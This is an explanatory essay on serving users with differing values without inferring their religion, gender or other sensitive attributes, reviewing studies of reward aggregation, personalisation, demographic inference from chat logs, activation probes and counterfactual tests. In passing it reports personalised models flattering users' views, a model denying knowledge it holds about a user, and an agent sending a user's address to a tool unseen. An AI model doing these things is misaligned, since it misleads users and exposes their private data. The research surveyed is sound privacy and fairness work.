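# Serving users with differing values without inferring their sensitive attributes

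## Why serving differing values seems to require knowing who the user is

AI assistants advise people who disagree about what matters. A woman might ask one whether to accept a much better job five hundred miles away when her father is eighty-three and lives alone near her. Some people in her position want the case for going, with a plan for visits and paid care. Others would find that answer cold because they think grown children should live near their parents, and they want help making the smaller career work. Neither group has made a mistake for the assistant to correct. An assistant that knew which group she belonged to could help her more. But the obvious clues (her religion, culture and politics) are sensitive attributes, meaning facts that the law protects or that people commonly keep private. Guessing them from her writing may invade her privacy or stereotype her.

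Requests like hers make up a small share of what assistants do. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It classed 92 of them as personal advice. In 23 of those, a quarter of the advice and about one message in 430 overall, the values at stake came from different quarters of a standard map of human values, as achievement and care for others do. The true share is probably higher because the count leaves out conflicts that surface later in a conversation or inside other tasks, though 23 cases are too few to give a precise figure.

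### How pooled ratings produce one answer for everyone

Developers train most assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then adjust the assistant to produce answers that score highly. The reward model's input includes the prompt and the answer but nothing about the rater, so when a devout rater and a secular one disagree, their disagreement looks like random error.

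The usual way to fit the scores assumes that raters prefer answer a to answer b with probability exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))), where u is the score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters want different things, the fitted scores rank answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by the average probability that each beats another one when a random rater compares them.

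Suppose the woman's question has three possible answers: go, stay, and a balanced one. If 60% of raters rank them go, balanced, stay, and the other 40% rank them the opposite way round, "go" wins 60% of its comparisons, "balanced" 50% and "stay" 40%. The assistant learns to say "go", and 40% of people get the answer they like least. Now suppose 55% rank them go, balanced, stay, and 45% rank them balanced, stay, go. "Go" still wins 55% of its comparisons, but "balanced" wins 72.5%, since everybody prefers it to "stay", and the assistant learns the compromise although most raters wanted something else. This lean towards consensus is a known property of the Borda count, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Either way the training yields a single order of merit for everyone who types the same words. (The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, so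 real reward models only approximate it.)

The harm can fall on the people who had most to gain. Siththaranjan and his co-authors imagine a college-admissions assistant whose mostly well-off users give low ratings to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority but seriously harms students who needed it to afford college.

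It is harder to determine how narrow real assistants are. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among answers that the researchers had selected to lean towards opposite values. In the paper's example, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that speaks to their faith, while others want to hear that healing takes time. In English, the answers from 21 leading models of the time were almost all secular and individualist, and only 41% of participants' preferences fell in the region the models covered. That figure describes positions on two broad scales, so it does not mean that 59% of people disliked what the models wrote.

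### Adapting to the individual

One remedy is to adapt a model's behaviour to each user's preferences or values instead of averaging. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) examines this approach, called personalised alignment. An ordinary language model estimates p(next word | words so far), while a personalised one estimates p(next word | words so far, user). Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what information "user" should include.

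Their first argument for it concerns power. Fewer than 100 people, following guidelines from a few developers, typically gave the feedback that set earlier models' defaults for hundreds of millions of people. A model that adapts to its users could save them from repeating instructions, accommodate ethical and religious commitments that the defaults don't, work better for speakers of neglected dialects, and give people some control over the tool.

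The same adaptation creates risks. A user may come to depend on a model that fits her well. A model that learns her convictions can repeat them back to her, and at scale this could split the public into groups that hear only their own views. The data it needs puts her privacy at risk, and others could manipulate her using the same profile that helps the model advise her. Kirk and her co-authors also list "essentialism and profiling", meaning sorting people into categories by demographics or location without their consent. They expect profiling and privacy invasion to be more likely when a model infers traits than when users state them. But explicit ratings do more to lock in a user's existing tastes.

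Their taxonomy does not rank any of this by likelihood, and later evidence on usefulness is mixed. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on the LaMP benchmark. But Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, collected 550 real conversations and had people evaluate the results. People judged the personalised answers no better than generic ones, while language models acting as judges rated them highly, according to the team's summary, Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026). Tests have also shown some of the predicted harms. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* found that giving models personal context led to more irrelevant personal references, narrower answers and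 more flattery of the user's views.

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits on personalisation. The law forbids some of it, such as a model tuned to incite genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, so one may allow far-left or far-right assistants and another only centrist ones. Users decide the rest, such as reading level, style and what the assistant remembers. A lower tier cannot override a higher one. These tiers mostly govern what a personalised model may produce. They leave open how it may learn who the user is, including by guessing, which is what the woman with the job offer would object to if she had a complaint.

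### Serving many views at once

Pluralistic alignment is the wider aim of designing a model to serve people whose values conflict, whether or not it adapts to each of them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

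- Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers: expand widely, expand with exemptions, leave things as they are. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a public treats as acceptable. Somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, and a badly drawn window gives weak positions equal billing.
- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a chosen perspective, for example that access for people with limited mobility comes first. If the perspective is a broad social group, the model may flatten the people in it.
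- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. If half the residents want broad expansion, half the model's answers favour it. A common prejudice then comes out as often as people hold it.

These forms need very different amounts of information about the woman with the job offer. Laying out the reasonable answers requires none. Matching a distribution requires a survey of some population, and the advice she got would then depend on chance; Sorensen and his co-authors have in mind uses such as simulating survey respondents. Steering the model to her perspective requires knowing that perspective, which she could state herself or the model could guess.

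Wu and Bodhwani distinguish personalisation from the three forms of pluralism. A model that predicts what each user wants may not cover the disagreement in a population, and one that matches a population may still answer a given person badly. They also sorted 29 papers by the form of pluralism each pursued, counting a paper more than once if it pursued several. Of the 38 resulting entries, 18 were distributional, 16 steerable and only 4 Overton. Their search rules shaped those counts, but Overton pluralism, the form that needs no knowledge of the user, seems to have been studied least.

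### The dilemma in four premises

The worry that good service and guessing come as a package rests on four premises.

1. A good answer depends on the user's values.
2. An assistant can learn those values only from who the user is.
3. Users rarely say who they are, so the assistant must infer it.
4. Inferring it is objectionable.

If all four hold, an assistant can serve people well or avoid inferring who they are, but not both. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a global dataset of values, describes a version of this problem at the country level. A model that defaults to the average values of a user's country risks stereotyping her, while one that ignores national tendencies risks treating different cultures as if they were the same.

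Premise 1 fails wherever one answer suits nearly everyone. A builder can test it by sorting requests into those that call for tailoring and those that do not, and by seeing how well an assistant does with no profile at all. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers slight evidence that a single answer often satisfies people who differ. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three raters per prompt, and at least two answers won majority approval on 79% of prompts. The paper treats this as a loss, because picking one winner throws away other answers that people accept. Both readings fit the result, but neither deserves much weight, because the raters accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each judgment were an independent coin toss weighted to that rate, about 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-approved answers.

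Premise 2 is a claim about prediction, which can be tested by comparing how well demographic facts and value profiles (descriptions of what a person prioritises) predict the answers people want. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, list age, gender and education among the signals from which a system can infer preferences. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) gives reason for doubt because it found that demographic profiles led models to give stereotyped answers, which the paper distinguishes from personalised ones.

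Premise 3 confuses whether a model can infer a user's identity with whether it needs to. We can settle the first question by measuring what models infer from text, and the second by asking users what they value and acting on their answers.

Premise 4 is partly moral and legal, but it also depends on whether a model's guesses about users change its answers. If they never did, the only objection left would be about privacy. Testers therefore compare answers to requests that differ only in a cue, such as a name or a dialect. Philosophers and lawyers consider whether tailoring answers to an inferred identity wrongs a person even when the guess is right, and what the law allows. A builder who accepts the premise still has to check the finished assistant, because it may keep using guesses it no longer mentions.

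### What "inferring who the user is" covers

Suppose the woman mentions that she drives her father to Friday prayers. She has disclosed something about her father, but the assistant would be inferring from a cue if it concluded that she is Muslim herself. If she had written "I'm Muslim", she would have disclosed her faith but still not given the assistant an instruction. A declared preference goes further because the user deliberately gives it to the assistant to act on, such as a request to take her faith into account.

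An assistant might instead infer a preference from the same message, that she wants advice which takes her duties to her father seriously, without forming any view of her religion. The trouble starts when it assumes that she must want to hear about family duty because she is Muslim. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of models that listen to speech, warns that inferring preferences from age or gender can itself be stereotyping, and counts personalisation as appropriate only when the user explicitly asks for it. In practice, responding to a user's preferences is hard to separate from responding to their identity. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that chatbot recommendations reflect both what users want and who they are. Users may also welcome one kind of tailoring and reject another. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, in *Personalization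 Double Binds*, give the example of people who want their culture reflected in food suggestions but not in job suggestions.

A preference can also reveal a sensitive attribute. One of the imaginary users in the survey by Guan and colleagues wants the question "What happens after death?" answered from Christian scripture, and anyone who sees that preference learns her religion. Poole and Jahanbakhsh accordingly treat value profiles as sensitive personal data and ask for informed consent that the user can withdraw.

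There are also five things a system can do with an attribute, which discussions often run together.

- It can encode the attribute. The woman's religion leaves a trace in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, and researchers can look for that trace with a probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers.
- It can state the attribute, by writing "as a Muslim, you may feel".
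- It can use the attribute, giving family duty more weight than it would for another user. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, call this implicit personalisation: a model infers a user's background from cues and adjusts its answer to fit.
- It can store the attribute in memory, the set of facts about a user that an assistant keeps for later conversations.
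- It can pass the attribute on, for instance to a job-search tool.

A system can hold information about a user, state it, or pass it to other systems, and it can do one of these without the others. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) raises the possibility that a model holds knowledge about a user which she cannot see and which the model denies having. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) draws out such beliefs by having a model fill in a Wikipedia-style information box about the user, with fields for gender and religion. Once a model states a guess, *DAIQ* (2025) notes, other systems may log it or act on it, and the user ends up with a profile she can neither inspect nor correct. A system can also pass on facts that never appear in its replies. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) describes a shopping agent that sends a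 user's home address to an outside tool without showing it on screen.

Salha-Galvan and Xu think the privacy problem begins when a system derives sensitive knowledge beyond what the task needs or the user would reasonably expect, particularly if it then keeps that knowledge or reuses it elsewhere. They do not consider inference a violation in itself. Personalisation consists largely of inferring what people want, so blocking all inference would defeat its purpose. If they are right, premise 4 is too coarse, because it does not distinguish encoding a trace of the woman's religion while reading her message from filing it for an advertiser. A company could forbid the filing without being able to prevent the encoding.

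## What language models can work out about a user from text

Suppose the woman with the job offer has used the same assistant for a year, mostly for spreadsheets, recipes and emails to her father's doctor, and has never told it her religion or age. Researchers have three ways to find out what a model could still infer about her, and each measures something different.

In the simplest test, researchers give a model a user's messages, ask it to guess a trait such as her religion, and check the guess against a questionnaire she filled in. This shows what anyone with the messages could learn, including the assistant's maker, an advertiser or a thief. It doesn't show that an assistant infers her religion while fixing her spreadsheet, because the researchers told the model to guess.

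Researchers can look for guesses about the user that nobody asked for by using a probe to read the model's internal activations while it handles an ordinary request. A probe can detect information that the model never mentions, including information that it never uses.

Another way to test whether a model infers a user's attributes is to read what it writes. If a user asks for a story about "my culture" and the model puts a mosque in the first paragraph, it has made a guess about the user's religion. This test misses any guess that doesn't appear in the output.

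### Scoring a guess

Accuracy figures can easily mislead here because the groups differ in size. If seven of ten users are men and three are women, a program that always answers "man" is right 70% of the time without reading any text. A model that only matches this figure, called the majority-class baseline, has shown no skill.

Researchers therefore look at each group separately. Recall is the share of a group that the guesser correctly identifies, and precision is the share of its guesses for that group that are right. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Weighted F1 averages the groups' F1 scores in proportion to group size. The program that always answers "man" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.7 for men, so its F1 for men is 0.824. Its F1 for women is 0. Its weighted F1 is therefore 0.7 × 0.824 = 0.58, which looks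 like moderate skill even though the program can't distinguish men from women.

A program that finds two of the three women and mistakes one man for a woman has precision and recall of 6/7 for men and 2/3 for women, so its weighted F1 is 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.80. Weighted F1 still gives more weight to the larger group, so a program can score well while missing much of the smaller one. Recall for the smaller group is therefore worth checking separately.

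### The Reddit study of 2023

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which much of the later work builds on, gave nine models 5,814 Reddit comments from 520 profiles and asked them for eight facts about each writer, such as sex, location and income. GPT-4, then the strongest model, got 85.5% right with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%). In the paper's example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

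After a commercial tool had removed place names, ages, dates and words like "husband" from the text, GPT-4 still identified the writer's location about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The team estimated that using the model cost a hundredth as much as using human profilers.

Members of the research team labeled the Reddit profiles from what they could work out by reading them, without asking the users, and left out the labels they felt unsure of. They had also picked forums where people tend to reveal personal details. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about people who had left clues, not the accuracy to expect for a random user. Where the readers and the model relied on the same stereotype, the model's answer counted as correct.

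### Whole ChatGPT histories

Zaman and Garimella (2026) fixed both problems in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They paid crowd workers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories and report their own age, gender and country. They kept the 1,057 users who had more than ten messages.

People often told ChatGPT personal information outright. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, flagged such information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, and the median user disclosed something within the first 14% of their history. The labelling prompt included an instruction to presume that a question concerned the person asking it, which probably inflates the count. More than half of the flagged messages were about work and study, habits, or the user's state of mind. Only 0.3% were statements of gender, and 0.1% were statements of sexual orientation.

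To see what a model could infer beyond that, Zaman and Garimella had Llama remove every message in which users declared their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. "As a 25 year old woman, what should I do?" would go, while "How do I pay my loan?" would stay. The same model then read what was left, wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, and guessed. It chose from four age brackets and two genders, and named a country without a list to choose from. The weighted F1 scores were:

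| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Classifier using word and style statistics | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model's country score is the impressive one, though some of it was easy because Brazilians could be identified by their Portuguese. It's also unclear how many place names were left in the text the model received. Zaman and Garimella describe removing named entities, but elsewhere they write that they did this only to count disclosures, and the step worked only on English. The model identified gender correctly for 76% of users, compared with 66% for always answering "man". On age, it barely beat the statistical classifier.

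Llama 3.3 was well behind the best models by 2026, so a stronger model might infer more, unless it refused to guess. The donors were also younger, more technical and more fluent in English than their countries' populations, and Zaman and Garimella think this may have made their attributes easier to infer.

#### How early the signal appears

They had the model repeat each guess using the first 5% of a user's history, then 10%, and so on. For each user the model eventually got right, they recorded how much history it needed before its guess became and stayed correct. The median was 5%, the smallest share they tested, for country and gender, and 70% for age.

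These figures overstate how quickly messages reveal personal attributes. Donors averaged about a thousand messages, so 5% is about fifty. A model that tends to guess "man" without evidence will also be right about men from the start. The model needed 5% of the median man's history to identify his gender and 20% of the median woman's to identify hers, as such a tendency would produce. Overall accuracy is a better measure. With the first 5% of messages, the model got gender right 73% of the time, seven points above always answering "man", and the rest of the history added only three points. Accuracy on country improved much more, from 59% with the first 5% to 81% with the full history.

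#### Chat histories against search histories

Of the donors, 212 Indians also shared their Google searches and their YouTube searches and viewing records. Predictions from chat logs scored higher than those from the best of these other sources on age (0.54 against 0.49), education (0.78 against 0.73) and voting preference (0.52 against 0.46). They scored lower on religion (0.71 against 0.83), income (0.56 against 0.62) and, narrowly, gender (0.88 against 0.90). Zaman and Garimella conclude that ChatGPT logs are about as useful for profiling as search histories, and that each reveals different things.

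Religion matters most for the woman with the job offer, but the model's result for religion from chat logs is weaker than it looks. About four-fifths of Indians are Hindu. If the 212 donors matched the country, answering "Hindu" every time would score about 0.71, the same as the model scored from the chat logs. The model did better with YouTube searches because people type in the names of prayers and scriptures.

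#### Who the model got wrong

Llama misclassified 165 of the 360 women (46%) as men, but only 56 of the 697 men (8%) as women. It gave no usable answer for another 14 women, which left its recall for women at 0.50. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in that age group.

Zaman and Garimella reviewed 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions: technical topics suggest a man, technical skill suggests a Westerner, fluent English suggests an American, and an interest in current things suggests youth. The explanations are weak evidence on their own, because models often misdescribe what produced their answers. But the model's errors fit these assumptions. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or Britain 113 times out of 124.

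Zaman and Garimella overstate one result when they write in their discussion that the model mistook about a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis for Americans or Britons. Those shares, about 140 people, cover everyone from Nigeria and Pakistan whom the model assigned to any wrong country, and it placed only 113 people from the whole cohort in the US or Britain. Its precision for India was 0.88, so it must also have mistaken about 60 people from the other three countries for Indians.

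### A single conversation reveals much less

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can infer a user's demographics from a single conversation. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people who reported their own demographics. They gave Kimi K2.6, a large open model, one conversation at a time and asked it to fill in seven facts about the user.

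Kimi beat the majority-class baseline, which always guesses the largest group, on only two attributes, gender (an F1 of 0.59 against 0.50) and English proficiency (0.70 against 0.59). It scored slightly below the baseline on religion (0.59 against 0.60) and far below it on education (0.33 against 0.60). Like Llama, it named the most common groups too often.

The organisers of PRISM had asked people in well over half of these conversations to discuss their values or something controversial, so people had plenty of opportunity to reveal their religion. Kimi might have done a little better if Neplenbroek and her co-authors had not switched off its step-by-step reasoning to save money. It also refused to guess for about 500 conversations, mostly on controversial topics, which may have been the most revealing. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a chatbot can usually infer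 what kind of person it is talking to after one exchange. An assistant with access to a year of conversations is closer to what Zaman and Garimella tested.

### What the newest models can do

The strongest models of late 2026 can sometimes identify who wrote a text, not just infer the writer's demographics. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous peer reviews. It gave the username behind 69% of comments by Redditors with more than 500 posts in the past year. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

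A model can identify a writer from their prose only if it saw that person's writing in training. Claude Opus 5.5 was given 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it and named none of them. A model's rating of how familiar someone is, given beforehand, predicts whether it will recognise their prose. More reasoning helps when the writer is only slightly familiar. Fable's accuracy on Redditors it rated "a little familiar" rose from 8% at its lowest effort setting to 38% at its highest.

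Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have not published enough for a model to identify them from their writing. Those who have cannot hide their religion from an assistant if it appears anywhere on the web under the name they publish under. Removing the names from a log would not protect them either.

There is less evidence on how well language models guess the demographics of unknown people. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) had GPT-5.2 Thinking infer details about users from their conversations and scored the results. 45% of inferences about family composition and 67% of those about current residence received one of the top two scores. Percentages this coarse suggest that each is based on about a dozen users, so they are weak evidence.

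### Reading a model's activations

Each layer of a model produces a list of activations, which is 2,880 numbers long in the open model GPT-OSS. To build a probe for gender, researchers run the model on many texts by users whose gender they know and save the list h from one layer for each text. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) is near 1 for women and near 0 for men. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a new text's activations lie. If a formula this simple can separate the groups, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

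Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes for gender, race and class on 2,500 invented messages in which users stated all three. Each message also described someone else ("my neighbor is rich"), so that the probes would learn to track the user. They then applied the probes to messages that only hinted at these attributes.

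In Magistral, one of four open models in the study, the probe correctly ranked a randomly drawn pair of first names, one typically male and one typically female, 98.9% of the time. The more women an American occupation employs, the further its mention moved the activations towards "woman", with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. The results for foods, sports and cars agreed with the stereotypes that people had reported in a survey.

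#### What happens when users say who they are

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, asked how such hints compete with what a user has openly stated. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. Each began with an introduction and went on for six rounds of requests for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits, under one of four conditions:

- The user states nothing and mentions only neutral things, such as bread or watching films.
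- The user states nothing but mentions things that Americans associate with a group, such as miso soup for Asian users.
- The user states a group ("I am a 16-year-old") and mentions only neutral things.
- The user states one group and mentions things associated with another, like a man who talks about designing clothes.

They trained probes only on the introductions, with "no information" as one possible answer, and applied them as the conversation went on. They also measured which group the model gave the highest probability as the next words after "I think the race of this user is".

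After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. On Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. It changed less on the third model, OLMo 2.

Stating one's identity helped but did not always prevent a wrong inference. When the stated identity clashed with stereotypes in the rest of the conversation, the probe on Llama still assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Results were worse on Gemma, where the probe picked the stereotyped group more often than the stated one for some groups, including white and non-binary users. So even after a user states her identity, talking about her hobbies can lead the model to represent her as a member of a different group.

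These were small models from 2024, and six stereotyped topics in a row is more than most real conversations contain. With neutral topics, the probes on Llama and Gemma also increasingly classified users as children as the conversation went on, which casts some doubt on what they were measuring late in a conversation.

#### How far to trust a probe

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives stronger grounds for caution about a well-known 2024 result, in which Chen and colleagues used probes to read users' age, gender, education and class from the activations of Llama 2 with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that only counted words and letter sequences in the conversations, with no language model involved, reached 0.92 to 0.98. The wording alone was enough to predict these attributes, so the probes' accuracy can't show that the model had formed an internal representation of its user, though it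 may have.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's result is less open to this objection. A word-counter trained on "I'm a woman" could not infer gender from the name Emily. Their probes did so because the model links the name to being a woman. That link might still be only an association with the word "Emily", not a representation of the user as a woman.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that probes trained on users' explicit statements about themselves worked almost perfectly on similar statements but failed to recover what a model had inferred about users in natural conversations. Probes trained on those inferences generalized much better. A developer who tests an assistant only with statements like "I am a Muslim woman" could therefore miss what it infers about users in ordinary conversation.

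A model can encode information without that information affecting its answers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that a probe on a small Llama model could recover the gender of the name at the end of a message 72% of the time (chance is 50%), but changing the name had no effect on the model's answers.

### Whether a model offers its guess

Asking a model directly about a user's attributes is a poor test of what it has inferred. In the template conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues had users ask questions such as "What is my race?" after six rounds of stereotyped topics. The models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Yet when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian things asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Training seems to have taught these models not to answer the direct question, but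 Llama still guessed when the task required it.

The *DAIQ* audit gave 18 models 212 questions that contain no clue to the asker's identity, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and told the models to work out the asker's gender, race, class and education, and whether they lived in a city. The right response was to decline, which GPT-5 almost always did. GPT-4.1 Mini, Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed almost every time. The newer Claude Haiku 4.5 declined more often than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

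The guesses mostly described a white, well-off, educated city-dweller, usually a man. In the cruise example, however, the model guessed that the asker was a woman, on the grounds that women plan ahead. How often a model guessed also varied by attribute. Qwen2.5-72B seldom guessed race or gender but assigned an education level to more than 95% of the askers.

The prompt demanded a guess, so these rates are weak evidence of what the models do unasked. The answers also couldn't be checked, because there were no real askers. Size didn't explain the differences between models. Some small models declined to guess more often than large ones, so it seems developers can train this restraint.

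### What users expect

Users could protect themselves if they knew which of their sentences revealed personal facts. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short invented comments, each of which let a model infer one of eight facts about its writer, and asked which facts could be inferred. On average, participants identified 48% of them, compared with the 40% expected from ticking answers at random. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%), and frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

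Participants then learned which fact was exposed and tried to rewrite the comment to hide it. They succeeded 28% of the time. ChatGPT, given the same instructions, succeeded 50% of the time, and a tool built to remove personal details succeeded 24% of the time at best. People mostly changed the phrasing and left the clue in place. For example, one comment included the phrase "folks respected me driving them around more", which suggested the writer was a taxi driver, and a participant's rewrite still mentioned giving people "rides". Making the text vaguer worked about twice as often as paraphrasing.

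The participants hadn't written the comments, and people might try harder with their own secrets. They might also do worse, since nobody would tell them which fact their text revealed. Either way, it would be hard to argue that a user who mentions her weekend has agreed to whatever a model can deduce from it, because she probably doesn't know what that is. But knowing wouldn't bother everyone. After learning what the four comments they saw revealed, 28% of participants were not at all concerned about any of them.

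### Harm from right guesses and from wrong ones

A correct guess can harm a user by exposing something she chose not to mention. If an assistant works out that the woman with the job offer is Muslim, other people may learn it too. She may also be harmed by a wrong guess, because she may get advice meant for somebody else. This could happen if she left the faith years ago but the assistant takes her for a believer because she drives her father to Friday prayers.

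Zaman and Garimella point out that different people bear these harms. People who fit the model's assumptions are exposed, while women who write code and Pakistanis who write fluent English are misidentified. In their data, the model correctly identified 181 women and mistook 165 for men. A more accurate model would misidentify fewer women but expose more of them, so accuracy alone can't solve the problem. Declining to guess avoids both harms but gives up whatever good the guess might have done.

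The two harms can also occur together. In a country that punishes homosexuality, someone whom a model wrongly labels as gay faces the same danger as someone it labels correctly, so no error rate should reassure anyone about inferring such attributes. By contrast, a young male programmer whom a model correctly identifies as one may lose very little privacy, because the model would have guessed the same about nearly anyone who asked it about Linux.

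## Testing whether a model's guesses change its answers

A probe can detect a model's guess, but it can't show whether the guess changed the advice given to the woman with the job offer. To check, a tester can send an assistant two copies of her message that differ only in a cue to her identity (a counterfactual pair) and compare the answers.

### How to run the comparison

Suppose one copy of the user's message mentions that she drives her father to Friday prayers, and the other that she drives him to a Friday card game. The job, the distance and his age are the same in both. The tester sends each copy many times, each time in a new conversation with memory off, and counts how often the assistant favours staying.

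The tester needs to run each copy many times, because assistants choose their words partly at random and their answers to the same message vary. Suppose 30 of 50 answers to the first copy favour staying, compared with 22 of 50 for the second. To judge that gap, the tester randomly splits all 100 answers into two groups of 50, records the gap between the groups, and repeats this thousands of times. About one split in six produces a gap of eight or more, so the cue may well have had no effect. With 300 of 500 and 220 of 500, the percentages are the same, but a random split would almost never produce a gap that large.

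The tester also needs many different requests. In a 2024 OpenAI study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues stored the user's name as either Ashley or Anthony and asked ChatGPT to "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The answers split about evenly between the two meanings for one name and 95 to 5 for the other. Changing "5" to "some" made the difference disappear. A tester who used only one of these wordings could have reported a large gender effect or none, depending on which they chose.

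### What a cue changes besides the guess

Jin and colleagues put the test in causal terms. A text x has a meaning s, and the model may also infer from it a background b, such as "American". The answer y depends on s and perhaps on b. Implicit personalisation occurs if, for some pair of backgrounds,

P(y | do(b = b₀)) ≠ P(y | do(b = b₁)),

where "do" means setting the model's guess by hand and leaving everything else alone. In their example, a model that reads "What color is a football?" may take the spelling as American and answer "brown", while "colour" would get "black and white".

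They judged that nobody could yet find b inside a model and set it, so they proposed a workaround called indirect intervention. The tester takes a text typical of one background, rewrites it in the style of another while keeping its meaning, collects the model's answers to both versions, and repeats this for many texts. If each answer reduces to a number, such as an essay's grade, the tester averages the differences within pairs and compares the result with averages produced by randomly flipping the signs of those differences. For free text, the tester scores how similar the two answers are and checks whether the median score falls below a threshold. The threshold should be the similarity of two answers to the *same* text, or the tester will mistake ordinary variation for personalisation.

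This test works only if the rewrite changes nothing that matters except the model's guess about the writer, which is hard to achieve. To find out whether models write worse essays for speakers of African American English, one team had GPT-4 rewrite 518 essay prompts. In the example they print, the original asks for "specific reasons" to support the answer and the rewrite doesn't, so an essay could be worse because its instructions were worse. The version meant to sound like a second-language speaker is full of misspellings, which might make a model's answer worse even if the model had made no guess about the writer.

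Jin and colleagues report that only one of seven models, Alpaca, wrote significantly different essays for the different styles. By their stated threshold, six did, and the differences went in opposite directions in different models. Because of the rewrites, neither count is strong evidence. Their test of stated beliefs is cleaner. When a user first stated a false belief (for example, that the earth is flat) and then asked about something else, GPT-4's accuracy was seven points lower than when the user had stated a true one.

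The woman's message has the same problem as the essay prompts. A father who goes to Friday prayers may need a mosque nearby, and a good adviser would raise that if he might move with her. So a different answer could reflect a fact about him rather than a guess about her. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a test meant to avoid this problem by removing the identity markers and keeping every fact that bears on the task. Its grader rates only how far apart two answers are, and the cause of the difference is judged later, once there are many pairs to pool.

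More recent work has come closer to setting b by hand. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote matched conversations with and without cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, then asked five small open models to recommend films. Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with white users shifted them in none. They also subtracted the model's activations in the neutral conversation from those in the cued one. For the cues with strong effects, the larger this difference was, the more the recommendations changed (the highest correlation was 0.87). Removing the difference while the model wrote its answer weakened the cue's effect in some models and for some groups.

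That is good evidence that the internal difference helps cause the change in films. But that difference includes everything the cues added to the conversation. Someone who asks about playground games may be a parent choosing a film for a child, and this method can't tell whether the films changed because the model guessed that she was a child or because of the topic she raised.

### Advice that follows a real conversation

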